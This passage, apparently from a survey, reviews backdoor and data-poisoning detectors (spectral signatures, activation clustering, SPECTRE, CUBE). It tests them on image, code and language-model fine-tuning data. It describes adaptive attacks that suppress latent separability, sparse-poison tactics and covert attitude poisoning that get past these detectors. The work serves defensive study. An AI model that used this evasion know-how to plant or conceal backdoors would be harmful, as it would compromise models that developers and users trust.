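| Digit 1 | 15% | 15/85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Digit 2 | 15% | 15/85 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Digit 4 | none | 30/70 | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% | 15/85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Speed-limit signs | none | 37/63 | 0.11 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 30% | 29/71 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | none | 45/55 | 0.09 | 5.83 |
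| Negative reviews | 10% | 9/91 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative reviews | none | 44/56 | 0.07 | 315.5 |

Cluster size doesn't distinguish the poisoned warning signs from the clean 4s, since a limit of 35% would flag both and a limit of 25% would flag neither. The silhouette score doesn't help, because the warning signs score 0.09 with or without the poison. Across all ten classes, a silhouette threshold of 0.12 would catch eight poisoned classes with no false alarms, but it would miss the warning signs and the 2s. Only two of the ten poisoned classes scored above 0.25, the level usually treated as weak evidence of real clusters.

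In the warning-sign class, 2-means separated the poison perfectly, but the defender would have had no quick way of knowing it, probably because warning signs vary so much that a planted group doesn't stand out. The retraining test gave every poisoned class a score of 0.13 or less and every clean class 3.54 or more, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best of the three tests.

Retraining a network for each suspect cluster takes a lot of compute, however, and later software tends to use tests that need no retraining. The benchmark BackdoorBench offers four: smaller cluster, relative size, distance and silhouette score. The silhouette score is the default in the *training_filtering* documentation for TrojanVision, another software library. So when a later paper reports that activation clustering missed an attack, 2-means may have separated out the poisoned examples and the test may have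 wrongly cleared their cluster.

Tamang's version of the size test flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 96.0% of the poison when a third of the target class was poisoned. When half was poisoned, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The rule treats an even split as clean, which may explain the failure, but Tamang did not check whether 2-means had separated the poisoned images from the clean ones.

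On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of five runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. Tamang has no explanation for this. Each class has 5,000 images, so the counts would fit a single class splitting about 35/65 in one run and 30/70 in the other, with the smaller cluster just under the limit each time. The clean 4s in the 2018 experiments split the same way.

### Why poison should resemble its source

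Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect poisoned and clean examples to separate clearly. A network with a successful backdoor must still tell ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed-limit signs, so it has to represent the two classes differently. A poisoned stop sign is still mostly a stop sign, so its representation should be close to those of ordinary stop signs. Nothing in training pushes the network to separate one kind of speed-limit sign from another, so the natural variation within a class should be smaller. A plot of the merged-digit experiment is consistent with this: the marked 4s, 5s and 6s lay together, close to the real 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s that shared a label were not nearly as well separated from each other.

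Tran and colleagues had instead emphasized the trigger, which training amplifies until it overrides the rest of the picture. Both effects could be present in the same network. But the argument from the source class doesn't apply to clean-label attacks, which have no source class. The retraining test would probably fail there as well, because a new network that had never seen the altered pictures would tend to give them the label they already have, and the cluster would pass as clean.

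Chen and colleagues also argued that the method would be hard to evade for an attacker with only partial control of training. The attacker would have to make poisoned examples whose activations resemble the target class whatever choices the developer makes. Known techniques for fooling classifiers can push a particular image's activations towards the target class by changing its pixels slightly, but the network might memorise those images, and the backdoor might then not work on new ones. The attacker could also perturb each new input, but that would give up the main convenience of a backdoor, which is that anyone can trigger it with something as simple as a Post-it note.

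They concluded that there was "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" and called for further work. Their argument is reasonable, but it considers only attackers who disguise each poisoned image. Qi, Xie and colleagues later evaded the defense without any control over training, in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022).

### What both 2018 methods require

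Both methods work without trusted data or knowledge of the trigger, but they require class labels, a clean majority in each class, and a network already trained on the suspect data.

Both methods search one class at a time. Across a whole dataset the largest differences are between classes, so 2-means would tend to separate trucks from birds, and the direction of greatest variation would probably also reflect differences between classes. Labels also determine which examples are out of place, since a picture of a plane is suspicious only if it is labeled as something else, such as a bird. The film reviews were text, but each had one of two labels. When the desired output is a paragraph instead of a category, the defender has no ready-made group to search.

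The clean majority matters because both methods treat the smaller or more distant group as poisoned. Tran and colleagues' proof assumes a clean majority, and their version for finite datasets assumes that less than a quarter of the class is poisoned. Chen and colleagues also assume a clean majority when they use the silhouette score to pick out the smaller cluster. The defender needs an estimate of the poisoned fraction to set the removal quota for spectral signatures or the limit for the size test. The retraining test doesn't use cluster size directly, but Chen and colleagues tried it only on classes with at most 30% poison.

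Both teams reported failures on raw pixels, which is why the defender needs a trained network. Needing one also means that the attacker's examples help shape the representations the defender searches.

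## Latent separability: whether poisoned examples must stand apart

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE can find poison only if training gives poisoned and clean examples different hidden representations. Qi and colleagues call this the latent separability assumption. They define it to mean that, in a network trained in the usual way on a poisoned dataset, the representations of poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the attacker's target class, while the representations in each other class form a single cluster.

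A detector needs both claims to hold. The defender uses the contrast between classes to decide which class to clean, and the gap within that class to decide which examples to remove. If natural variety splits the clean classes as clearly as poison splits the target class, the gap alone is of little use.

When a detector misses an ordinary attack, one not designed to evade it, the poisoned examples may still be quite distinct, and a better detector may find them. A miss against an adaptive attack, which is designed to evade the detector, may mean that there is hardly any difference left to find. Published work reports failures of both kinds.

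### Why separation usually appears

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, as intuitions, not proofs. Tran and colleagues had already described one of them, a dominant trigger signal. Training amplifies the mark on a plane labelled "bird" until it overrides the rest of the picture.

The other explanation is that the network fits the poisoned examples with a separate shortcut rule, which uses the trigger and ignores the rest of the picture. It then learns two nearly unrelated tasks, recognising birds and spotting the mark, and training doesn't push it to represent the examples from both tasks alike. A gap could then appear even if the trigger's signal were modest, because the poisoned planes would still lack the features that real birds share.

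The two explanations are compatible, but neither shows that poisoned examples must separate from clean ones. Both become weaker if an attacker can get the network to weigh the trigger together with the image's ordinary content.

### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues tested the latent separability assumption on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, which is 0.3% of the dataset and about 3% of the target class. They trained a small ResNet from scratch for each of eight attacks. Six came from earlier work, and two were their own adaptive attacks, which change only the training data. Because random flips and crops affect how well detectors work, they trained networks with and without them. They reported each detector's better result, averaged over three runs, so the comparison favours the detectors.

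Among the ordinary attacks, BadNets uses a fixed patch, Blend mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and Dynamic and ISSBA vary the trigger from image to image. TaCT's trigger works only on images from chosen classes. The silhouette score here measures how far apart the poisoned and clean images lie, using their true labels rather than the clusters found by 2-means.

| Attack | Attack success with no defence | Poison that spectral signatures removed | Poison that activation clustering removed | Poison that SPECTRE removed | Silhouette score |
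|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 63.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.39 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% | 0.44 |
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.40 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

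SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from all six ordinary attacks, so the poison must have been distinct in each. The 2018 methods still missed much of it.

### Distinct poison that the 2018 methods missed

Activation clustering removed all the poisoned images for BadNets, none for Blend and ISSBA, and about a third for the other three attacks, which looks like success in one run out of three. The failures seem to lie in the clustering rather than in the test that follows it. Qi and colleagues flagged any cluster that held less than 35% of its class, so they would have flagged a cluster containing only the 150 poisoned images, which were about 3% of the class. Where the method flagged nothing, 2-means must have split the class in some other way.

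A rough calculation suggests why. When 2-means splits a class into shares *e* and 1 − *e* whose centres are a distance *d* apart, the split accounts for *e*(1 − *e*)*d*² of the class's total variance, and 2-means favours the splits that account for the most. If the clean class is bell-shaped and has variance σ² in its widest direction, halving it across that direction accounts for 2σ²/π, or about 0.64σ². Isolating a planted group that makes up 3% of the class accounts for more only if the group's centre is more than about 4.7σ from the clean average. At 15%, a typical rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments, the required distance is only about 2.2σ.

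The calculation also predicts that more poison should make clustering easier, and in most cases it did. With 300 poisoned images, the required distance falls to about 3.5σ, and activation clustering removed 85% of the poison from Blend, 96% from Dynamic and all of it from the clean-label attack, but still none from ISSBA.

Hayase and colleagues saw the same weakness when they specified which of the two clusters the clustering method should clean. With 500 images marked by a single pixel, the trigger worked 94.2% of the time before cleaning and 82.0% after cleaning and retraining.

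Spectral signatures did better than clustering in the 150-image comparison, removing 63.5% of the ISSBA poison and 62.9% of the TaCT poison. About 55 poisoned images remained in each dataset. After retraining, the ISSBA trigger worked 1.1% of the time and the TaCT trigger 96.4% of the time, so a defender could not tell from the removal rate alone whether the backdoor had survived.

Spectral signatures can also miss nearly all the poisoned examples. In one of Hayase and colleagues' clean-label attacks, 125 poisoned images produced a trigger that worked 84.3% of the time. Spectral signatures removed 1 of them, activation clustering 17 and SPECTRE all 125. When they overlaid a faint wave pattern on 500 images, the trigger worked 97.5% of the time before spectral filtering and 97.6% after it. SPECTRE reduced this to 0.4%. The attacker did nothing to hide from the detector in either case, so these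 were ordinary failures, and better statistics fixed them.

Examining a different layer sometimes solves the problem. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested activation clustering on all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger moves every class to the next one, and on untargeted attacks, in which the poisoned images get random labels. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clustering found at most 0.04% of the poisoned images in the all-to-all attacks and 0.66% in the untargeted ones, while flagging about a tenth of the clean images. Yet clustering had worked almost perfectly when Chen and colleagues moved each class to the next on handwritten digits.

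Hou and colleagues plotted the representations layer by layer. For an all-to-all patch attack, the poisoned images stood apart in shallow and middle layers but merged with the clean ones deeper in the network. Activation clustering uses only the last hidden layer. They then built a detector that collects the most abnormal values from every hidden layer and looks for an unusually tight cluster. It found 96% to 100% of the poison in the all-to-all attacks and 81% to 100% in the untargeted ones, with false-positive rates below 0.3%. The poison rate was more than thirty times that of Qi and colleagues, so these results are weak evidence about sparse poison. But they show that a class can look uniform in one layer and divided in another, so a defender who finds no separation in the last layer cannot conclude that no layer separates the poison.

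### Attacks that suppress the separation

The two adaptive attacks in the table caused a different kind of failure, in which the groups themselves had moved closer together. Qi and colleagues measured silhouette scores of 0.11 and 0.09 for these attacks, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 for the ordinary ones. After SPECTRE's filtering and retraining, the triggers still worked 69.0% and 94.8% of the time.

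Spectral signatures removed 13.3% and 10.0% of the adaptive poison. It discards 225 images from each class, and a random choice of 225 from the target class would include about 4.4% of the poison, so the method still picked up a faint signal. SPECTRE removed no Adaptive-Patch poison in three runs, although random removal from the target class would have caught six or seven poisoned images per run. SPECTRE cleans only the class with the highest average outlier score, so it most likely chose the wrong class. If so, the attack defeated the part of the assumption about the contrast between classes, and SPECTRE never searched the target class for the gap between poisoned and clean images.

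This would also explain an apparent reversal on VGG-16, where spectral signatures removed 59.3% and 53.3% of the adaptive poison and SPECTRE removed none. Spectral signatures cleans every class, so it cannot choose the wrong one. On a third network, MobileNet-V2, both methods failed, with spectral signatures removing about 3%.

SPECTRE can fail in the same way without an adaptive attacker. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with many classes of unequal size, it removed none of the poison from the Dynamic, TaCT or Blend attacks, although their triggers worked between 86% and 100% of the time. Spectral signatures removed 71% to 97.5% of the poison from the same attacks, but also removed about 18% of the clean images. No detector was consistently the best in these experiments.

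Qi and colleagues ran controls to test whether the adaptive attacks succeeded because of their concealment or because they used different triggers and very little poison. Neither the different triggers nor the small amount of poison was enough to get past SPECTRE. When they used the triggers of Adaptive-Patch without the concealment, the attack worked every time, but SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison. When they cut the ordinary Blend attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them, and retraining reduced the trigger's success from 69.7% to 8.7%.

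Earlier attackers made poisoned and clean examples indistinguishable by controlling the training procedure. Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only a small part of the data can achieve much of the same effect. Data screening is supposed to stop this second kind of attacker.

### When fine-tuning leaves the representations alone

An earlier paper supports the same conclusion for a different reason. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) considers a developer who downloads an image classifier, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer to distinguish two kinds of object. The poisoned images have correct labels and show no visible trigger. Across ten randomly chosen pairs of categories, the attack cut average accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures was still 98.2%.

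They then ran spectral signatures on the poisoned class, which held 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. They specified which class to examine and let the method remove 135 images. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images were poisoned. In the other two, 55 and 8 were.

Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 of the 100, so finding none in eight pairs means that the outlier score ranked the poisoned images as more typical than the clean ones. The poisoned images presumably sat near the class average along the direction of greatest variation. Saha and colleagues conclude that the two groups are not well separated, but their evidence supports only a weaker claim, because spectral signatures measures only one direction. Hayase and colleagues later listed this attack among those they would like different defences tested against.

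A plausible reason for the failure is that the layers producing the representation were frozen, so training on the poisoned data could not amplify a signal from the poison. Saha and colleagues designed the attack to pass a human reviewer, not to evade spectral signatures, so this too is an ordinary failure, but better statistics may not fix it.

When Saha and colleagues trained three layers instead of one, their attack weakened, and accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. *Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes the attack as effective only on hand-picked pairs of classes and only when the victim starts from a fixed pretrained model that the attacker knows. The second restriction seems correct, but the first is hard to reconcile with the original figures, which are almost the same for random and hand-picked pairs. However, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild,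 Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that poisoning and backdoor attacks are highly sensitive to the test setup, and that existing methods may not carry over to realistic settings.

### What concealment costs the attacker

Qi and colleagues varied the strength of the concealment in Adaptive-Blend while keeping 150 poisoned images. With the main concealing component off, the trigger worked 89.0% of the time and SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the poison. At the strength used in the main comparison, those figures fell to 76.5% and 6.9%. At a slightly higher strength SPECTRE removed nothing, and at the highest strength tested the trigger worked only 56.5% of the time. An attacker therefore gives up some reliability to avoid detection.

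Concealing the poisoned examples does not always make an attack much less successful. In the run that compared the two versions, Adaptive-Patch worked 98.8% of the time with concealment and 100% without it. On the traffic signs and on VGG-16, however, its success rate was only about 63%.

The attacker also has to keep the poison sparse. Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images from 50 to 1,000 and found that concealment was significantly worse by 1,000. They suggest that a pattern that appears often enough becomes so statistically prominent that the network learns a strong signal for it anyway. This limit helps a defender only modestly, because 150 images were plenty for a working backdoor.

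Some difference remains between the representations of poisoned and clean examples even when the detectors find nothing. Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the true labels to find the boundary that best divided the two groups. The adaptive attacks brought the groups much closer together than the ordinary ones did, but their distributions still differed. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a similar result for inputs to a deployed reasoning model, where a linear classifier trained on true labels separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUC of 1, even after two attempts to hide the trace. A developer screening data does not have those labels and would have to find the difference without them.

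Other defences can still weaken attacks that evade these detectors. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, reduced Adaptive-Patch's success rate to 2.2% but left Adaptive-Blend's at 72.4%. A method that retrains the model using clean images reduced the two rates to 19.5% and 9.5%, respectively, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than ten points.

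### Whether detection is possible without assumptions

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector can work without assumptions about the attack or the data, because the task is ill-defined without them. They treat a trigger as a feature, which is either present in an input or absent from it. Ordinary data contains many features that networks associate with labels, and some of them behave just like triggers.

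In one experiment, some of the cats in the training pictures wore hats, and all of the pictures had correct labels. The network learned to treat a hat as evidence for "cat", so adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed its answer towards "cat". In another experiment, a standard classifier trained on unaltered data answered "tennis ball" when a tennis ball was added to an ordinary photograph. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that antlers have the same effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

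A dataset might contain many images of cats in hats because an attacker added the hats or because the photographers liked cats in hats. If the images are the same in both cases, a detector that uses only the images and the network trained on them must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one. To do better, the defender has to assume something about what clean data looks like or how attackers behave.

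Calling the example contrived relies on an assumption about clean data. Hundreds of planes with the same yellow pixel and the label "bird" do not turn up by accident, and any sensible person would call them poison, but only because they know what natural photographs and correct labels look like.

A better objection is that the developer may not care where the hats came from, since a network that treats hats as evidence of cats is faulty whether or not anyone intended it. But the developer must then decide which features the network ought to use, and no measure of how the representations cluster can distinguish a good clue, such as antlers for a deer, from a poor one, such as hats for a cat.

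Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests a way to fail:

- Latent separability fails when an attacker suppresses the gap, as Qi and colleagues did.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or faint, and a hat is neither.
- Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. A well-made clean-label attack can violate this, because its poisoned images carry correct labels.
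- Defences with mathematical guarantees assume that the features a network needs each appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare, so these guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples if the network is to stay accurate.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a similar formal result in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector must decide whether an attacker has mixed poison into a dataset, and it may see the whole dataset and even know the exact distribution of clean data. It must work for every clean distribution and every poison distribution that differs from it by at least a set amount. They show that if the number of possible examples is unlimited, every detector does no better than chance on some pair of clean and poison distributions.

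Suppose, as a simplified case, that clean examples are drawn evenly from a trillion possibilities and the attacker draws from an unknown one-hundredth of them. Every poisoned example is then also a normal example. The only sign of poisoning is that some examples repeat sooner than they would in clean data, and repeats are rare until the dataset is very large. With these numbers, the theorem's bound implies that any detector needs at least 127,000 examples to get its error down to 10%. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the required number has more than 3,600 digits.

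The theorem is weaker evidence against practical detectors than it may sound, because it covers every possible poison distribution, including poison that would have no effect on the trained network. A defender who cares only about effective backdoors faces a narrower problem. Pichler and colleagues say that the result does not rule out detection in specific settings. They also observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models and omit the false-positive rate on clean ones. That rate can be high. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, spectral signatures discarded 15% of a dataset that contained no poison.

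### Testing a different assumption

Some assumption is unavoidable, and Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the average output, on examples that have a given feature, of networks whose training data contained exactly *k* other examples with it. The feature's strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the change that one more such example makes. For example, a few more pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a network's answers on that breed, while a few more pictures containing sky change very little.

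This assumption is attractive because it is linked to the attacker's goal. A network trained without the poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger, while one trained on all of them gives the attacker's chosen output, so that output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should flag the trigger but not that feature.

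They tested the assumption on eight ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, four with wrong labels and four clean-label. They estimated strengths by training 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, then used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to measure how well the trigger's estimated strength picked those examples out. The AUC was at least 0.97 in seven experiments and 0.61 in the eighth, which had one of the highest poison rates.

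The eighth failed because half the dataset still contained more than a thousand poisoned images, enough to teach the trigger completely. One more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. When the researchers trained on random 30% subsets instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. They found the problem by plotting the network's output against the number of poisoned examples, which a defender could not do without knowing which examples were poisoned. A defender could try several subset sizes but could not tell from the data which one to trust.

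The detector itself works without that knowledge, by searching for a group of examples that strongly influence each other. It is less accurate, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.96 across the eight attacks. Removing the top-scoring 10% of the data (20% in the experiment that had failed the check) and retraining still raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger to between 83% and 85% in every experiment, from as low as 11%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

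In the same experiments, the detectors that rely on latent separability failed to stop most of the wrong-label attacks. In the attack that poisoned 1.5% of the data, the network classified 19.9% of the images with the trigger correctly without a defence, 19.7% after activation clustering, 20.2% after SPECTRE and 31.0% after spectral signatures. Across the four wrong-label attacks, only one run of spectral signatures came close to undoing the damage, with 78.2% correct.

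SPECTRE was nearly perfect against the ordinary attacks in Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, and Khaddaj and colleagues do not explain why it failed in theirs. They used a different network and at least five times as many poisoned images, and either difference could matter. None of their eight attacks was adaptive, so the strongest-feature assumption has not been tested against the kind of attack that defeated latent separability. An attacker who knew about the assumption would presumably design a trigger just weaker than the strongest natural feature.

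A defender with trusted data can also avoid relying on latent separability. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022), from the same group as the adaptive attacks, uses a small reserved set of clean images, too few to train an accurate classifier, together with the suspect data during training. The defender must assume that the reserved images are clean and roughly resemble the rest of the clean data. An attacker who can only add examples to the suspect dataset cannot contaminate the reserved images.

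## Outlier detection on code and on fine-tuning data for language models

Nearly all the detectors described so far were run on datasets in which each example had one label from a short list. Fine-tuning data for a language model instead consists of prompts and responses, and a response may be a summary, a program or a page of advice. To run the older methods on this data, a developer has to make choices that an image classifier's labels and design already determine.

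The 2018 methods search one class at a time. Without classes, the developer must decide which examples to compare with each other. The developer can treat the whole file as one group, but the direction of greatest variation may then only separate types of task, such as poems from arithmetic. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a related reason why defences built for classifiers work poorly on generative models. Many of these defences examine a classifier's few output scores, while a generative model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary at every step.

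A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so the developer has to pick one token or average over many. Averaging can hide a short malicious passage in a long response. Suppose a malicious link takes up ten tokens of a 200-token response and moves their vectors 8 units from where clean ones would be. The average over the response moves by only 0.4. The last token's vector would probably reveal a link at the end of the response, but might not reveal one in the middle.

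The choice of layer also matters. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that examines gradients, the changes to the weights that training on an example would make. It reports F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged examples that are really poisoned. With a tenth of the data poisoned, F1 was 99.8% for gradients at the model's output layer and 18.2% for the best feed-forward block in the middle layers. Flagging every example would also give 18.2%, so the automatic threshold failed completely there. The detector's scores still separated poisoned from clean examples fairly well, since the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 95.4%, but choosing that threshold requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

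### Spectral signatures on code models

Researchers tested these choices early on models of code. A code model might write a one-sentence summary of a function, and an attacker might want it to describe dangerous functions as safe. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) adapted spectral signatures to such models. Scoring examples along the single direction of greatest variation did not work, but scoring them along the top several directions found almost all the poison. Later studies mostly used ten directions and reported mediocre results.

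In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the method or its settings were to blame for poor detection. They used Python functions with written summaries and gave every poisoned function the same false summary, "This function is load from the disk safely." A fixed trigger was always the same piece of code that does nothing, a random trigger was do-nothing code that varied between examples, and a tailored trigger renamed variables to suit the function. The paper calls tailored triggers "adaptive", but they adapt to the program, not to the detector. The researchers tested each type of trigger with 1%, 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, and all nine attacks worked every time when there was no defence.

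The researchers varied three settings: the number of directions (1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 or 50), the code model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of examples removed (10% or 15%). They removed the highest-scoring examples regardless of label. For each of the 28 combinations and each attack, they retrained the model on the remaining examples and tested the trigger again. The table compares the usual setting, which uses ten directions and removes a share of examples equal to 1.5 times the poison rate, with the best setting they found for each attack.

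| Trigger | Poison rate | Trigger success after the usual setting | Trigger success after the best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Random | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Random | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Tailored | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Tailored | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

At a 1% poison rate, both settings reduced every trigger's success to zero. Le and colleagues say that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, but their results show a difference in trigger success in only five. The improvements are large, but the researchers picked each best setting after seeing how the retrained model behaved. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do that, so the last column is closer to an upper limit on the method's performance than to its performance in practice. Averaged over all the attacks and settings, the trigger still worked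 78% of the time after 10% of the data was removed and 67% after 15% was removed.

The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a 1% poison rate, the trigger worked 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. A rare group adds little variance, so its direction is unlikely to be the most variable one but may well be among the top 50.

Le and colleagues recommend using few directions at higher poison rates, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Using fewer directions lowered trigger success by about 6 points at a 5% poison rate and 1.5 points at 10%, but the confidence intervals extend 6 to 12 points either side of each average. They also found no single best representation model, since CodeBERT did better against fixed and random triggers and CodeT5 did better against tailored ones.

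The examples that the method missed show that ordinary variation among functions interferes with detection. With CodeBERT and a 1% poison rate, the poisoned functions it missed averaged 114 tokens, against 92 for those it caught. With CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter, averaging 74 tokens against 102. Length seems to affect the outlier score in opposite directions in the two models, so a developer can't correct for it with a simple rule.

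### How to choose settings without retraining

Retraining for every setting takes a lot of compute (the study took 1,260 hours on high-end processors), so researchers usually choose settings by detection rate. Le and colleagues found that detection rate had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the defence finally worked, and close to zero at poison rates of 5% and 10%. The share of the remaining data that is clean had a correlation of 0.76, and they recommend using it instead.

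The difference comes from how many poisoned examples remain after filtering. Suppose a filter removes 1,500 of 10,000 examples, including 90% of the poisoned ones. If 100 examples were poisoned, 10 remain among 8,500, or about 0.1%. If 1,000 were poisoned, 100 remain, or about 1.2%. In this study, a poison rate of 1% was enough for every attack to work every time.

But computing the cleanliness of the remaining data requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so the measure helps researchers compare settings on planted poison and doesn't directly help a developer with an unfamiliar file. The developer needs an estimate of the poison rate, which Le and colleagues suggest getting from the model's test scores. If the test data come from the same poisoned source, a heavily poisoned model will score surprisingly well because it reproduces the attacker's sentence perfectly. In their experiments,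 BLEU (a measure of overlap with the reference summaries) rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a 10% poison rate and changed by less than 2 points at 1%. They advise assuming a low rate, and so using many directions, unless the score is suspiciously high. Test scores won't reveal the poison rate if the attacker poisoned only the training data.

They also ran a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poison rate. Going from 10 directions to 50 cut the tailored trigger's success rate from 25% to 12.5% and the random trigger's from 100% to 50%, but the fixed trigger still worked every time. These figures are all multiples of an eighth, which suggests that they rest on few test examples. For the random trigger, the data left after filtering was 99.9568% clean with either setting, although the trigger worked twice as often with 10 directions as with 50. So the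 recommended measure can fail to reflect a difference that matters, and a few poisoned examples in ten thousand may be enough to keep a backdoor working.

All this evidence comes from one task in one programming language. The attack also suited the detector in one respect, because every poisoned example had the same output. A shared output acts partly like a class label, since the model has to learn the same response for the whole planted group.

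### Clustering hidden states in question-answering data

The same is true of the main tests on general language models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets with a tenth of the examples poisoned. Each poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click a malicious link. The defences they compared included CUBE, which clusters examples by their hidden representations and is the method in these tests most similar to activation clustering.

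CUBE found at least 98% of the poison in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the triggers stopped working after retraining. It also discarded a lot of clean data. On the FreebaseQA dataset, its F1 of about 40% implies that it removed roughly three clean examples for every poisoned one, or about a third of all the clean data. Even so, the model's accuracy fell by less than five points in every combination. A developer with plenty of data might accept these losses.

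Wu and colleagues plotted the last hidden states that CUBE uses and found a likely reason for the false alarms. The clean examples formed two clusters far apart, and so did the poisoned ones. The poison was therefore separable, but the clean data did not form the single cluster that latent separability also requires.

CUBE also depends on the poison rate. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its average F1 fell to 50% or less when more than half the data was poisoned, and it could not run on the smallest sample. They were promoting a rival detector that scores each example separately, so they had reason to test clustering where it is weakest, but both failures were to be expected from earlier results on images.

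### A hidden attitude in instruction-tuning data

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on instruction-tuning data, which consists of everyday requests with good responses. Training on the poisoned data gives a model a favourable attitude towards a target that the responses do not openly praise. The main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The poisoned rows look to a reader like short, correct answers to ordinary questions. They have no sentence in common, and the basic form of the attack uses no trigger.

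They measured the attitude by asking the trained model 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favorite religion" and counting how often it named the target. Across 32 training runs with four models, the model named the target an average of 51% of the time after training on poisoned data and 0.25% of the time after training on comparable clean data.

Two filters that inspect the text caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned rows. One flagged rows with unusually frequent words, and the other had a language model judge each row. Each had a basic version and a version with inside knowledge, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The basic judge caught between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned rows, while flagging 7.8% of the rows in a clean dataset. Both basic filters did catch every poisoned row in a conventional backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger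 word.

The researchers then tried four methods that look for outliers among vectors: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest. Isolation forest is a general-purpose method that scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. After filtering the data with each method, they trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the remaining rows and counted how often it named the target.

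| Target | No filter | Random removal of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

The model still showed the attitude in 30% to 82% of its answers. Activation clustering did better than random removal by 6 to 14 points on all four targets, but each figure comes from one training run and 50 questions. The standard error from 50 questions is about 7 points, so a small benefit would be hard to tell from none. SPECTRE and isolation forest did better than random removal on only some targets, and spectral signatures did no better on any.

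Two other defences had more effect. Rewriting every response with another model reduced the average rate across four student models to 36%, compared with 56% after random removal. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled examples of the poison, which no real defender would have. Filtering with it eliminated the pro-Stalin attitude but left the others at 34% to 56%. The classifier also identified the Stalin rows most reliably, so at least for that target, the poisoned text differs from clean text in a way a program can learn.

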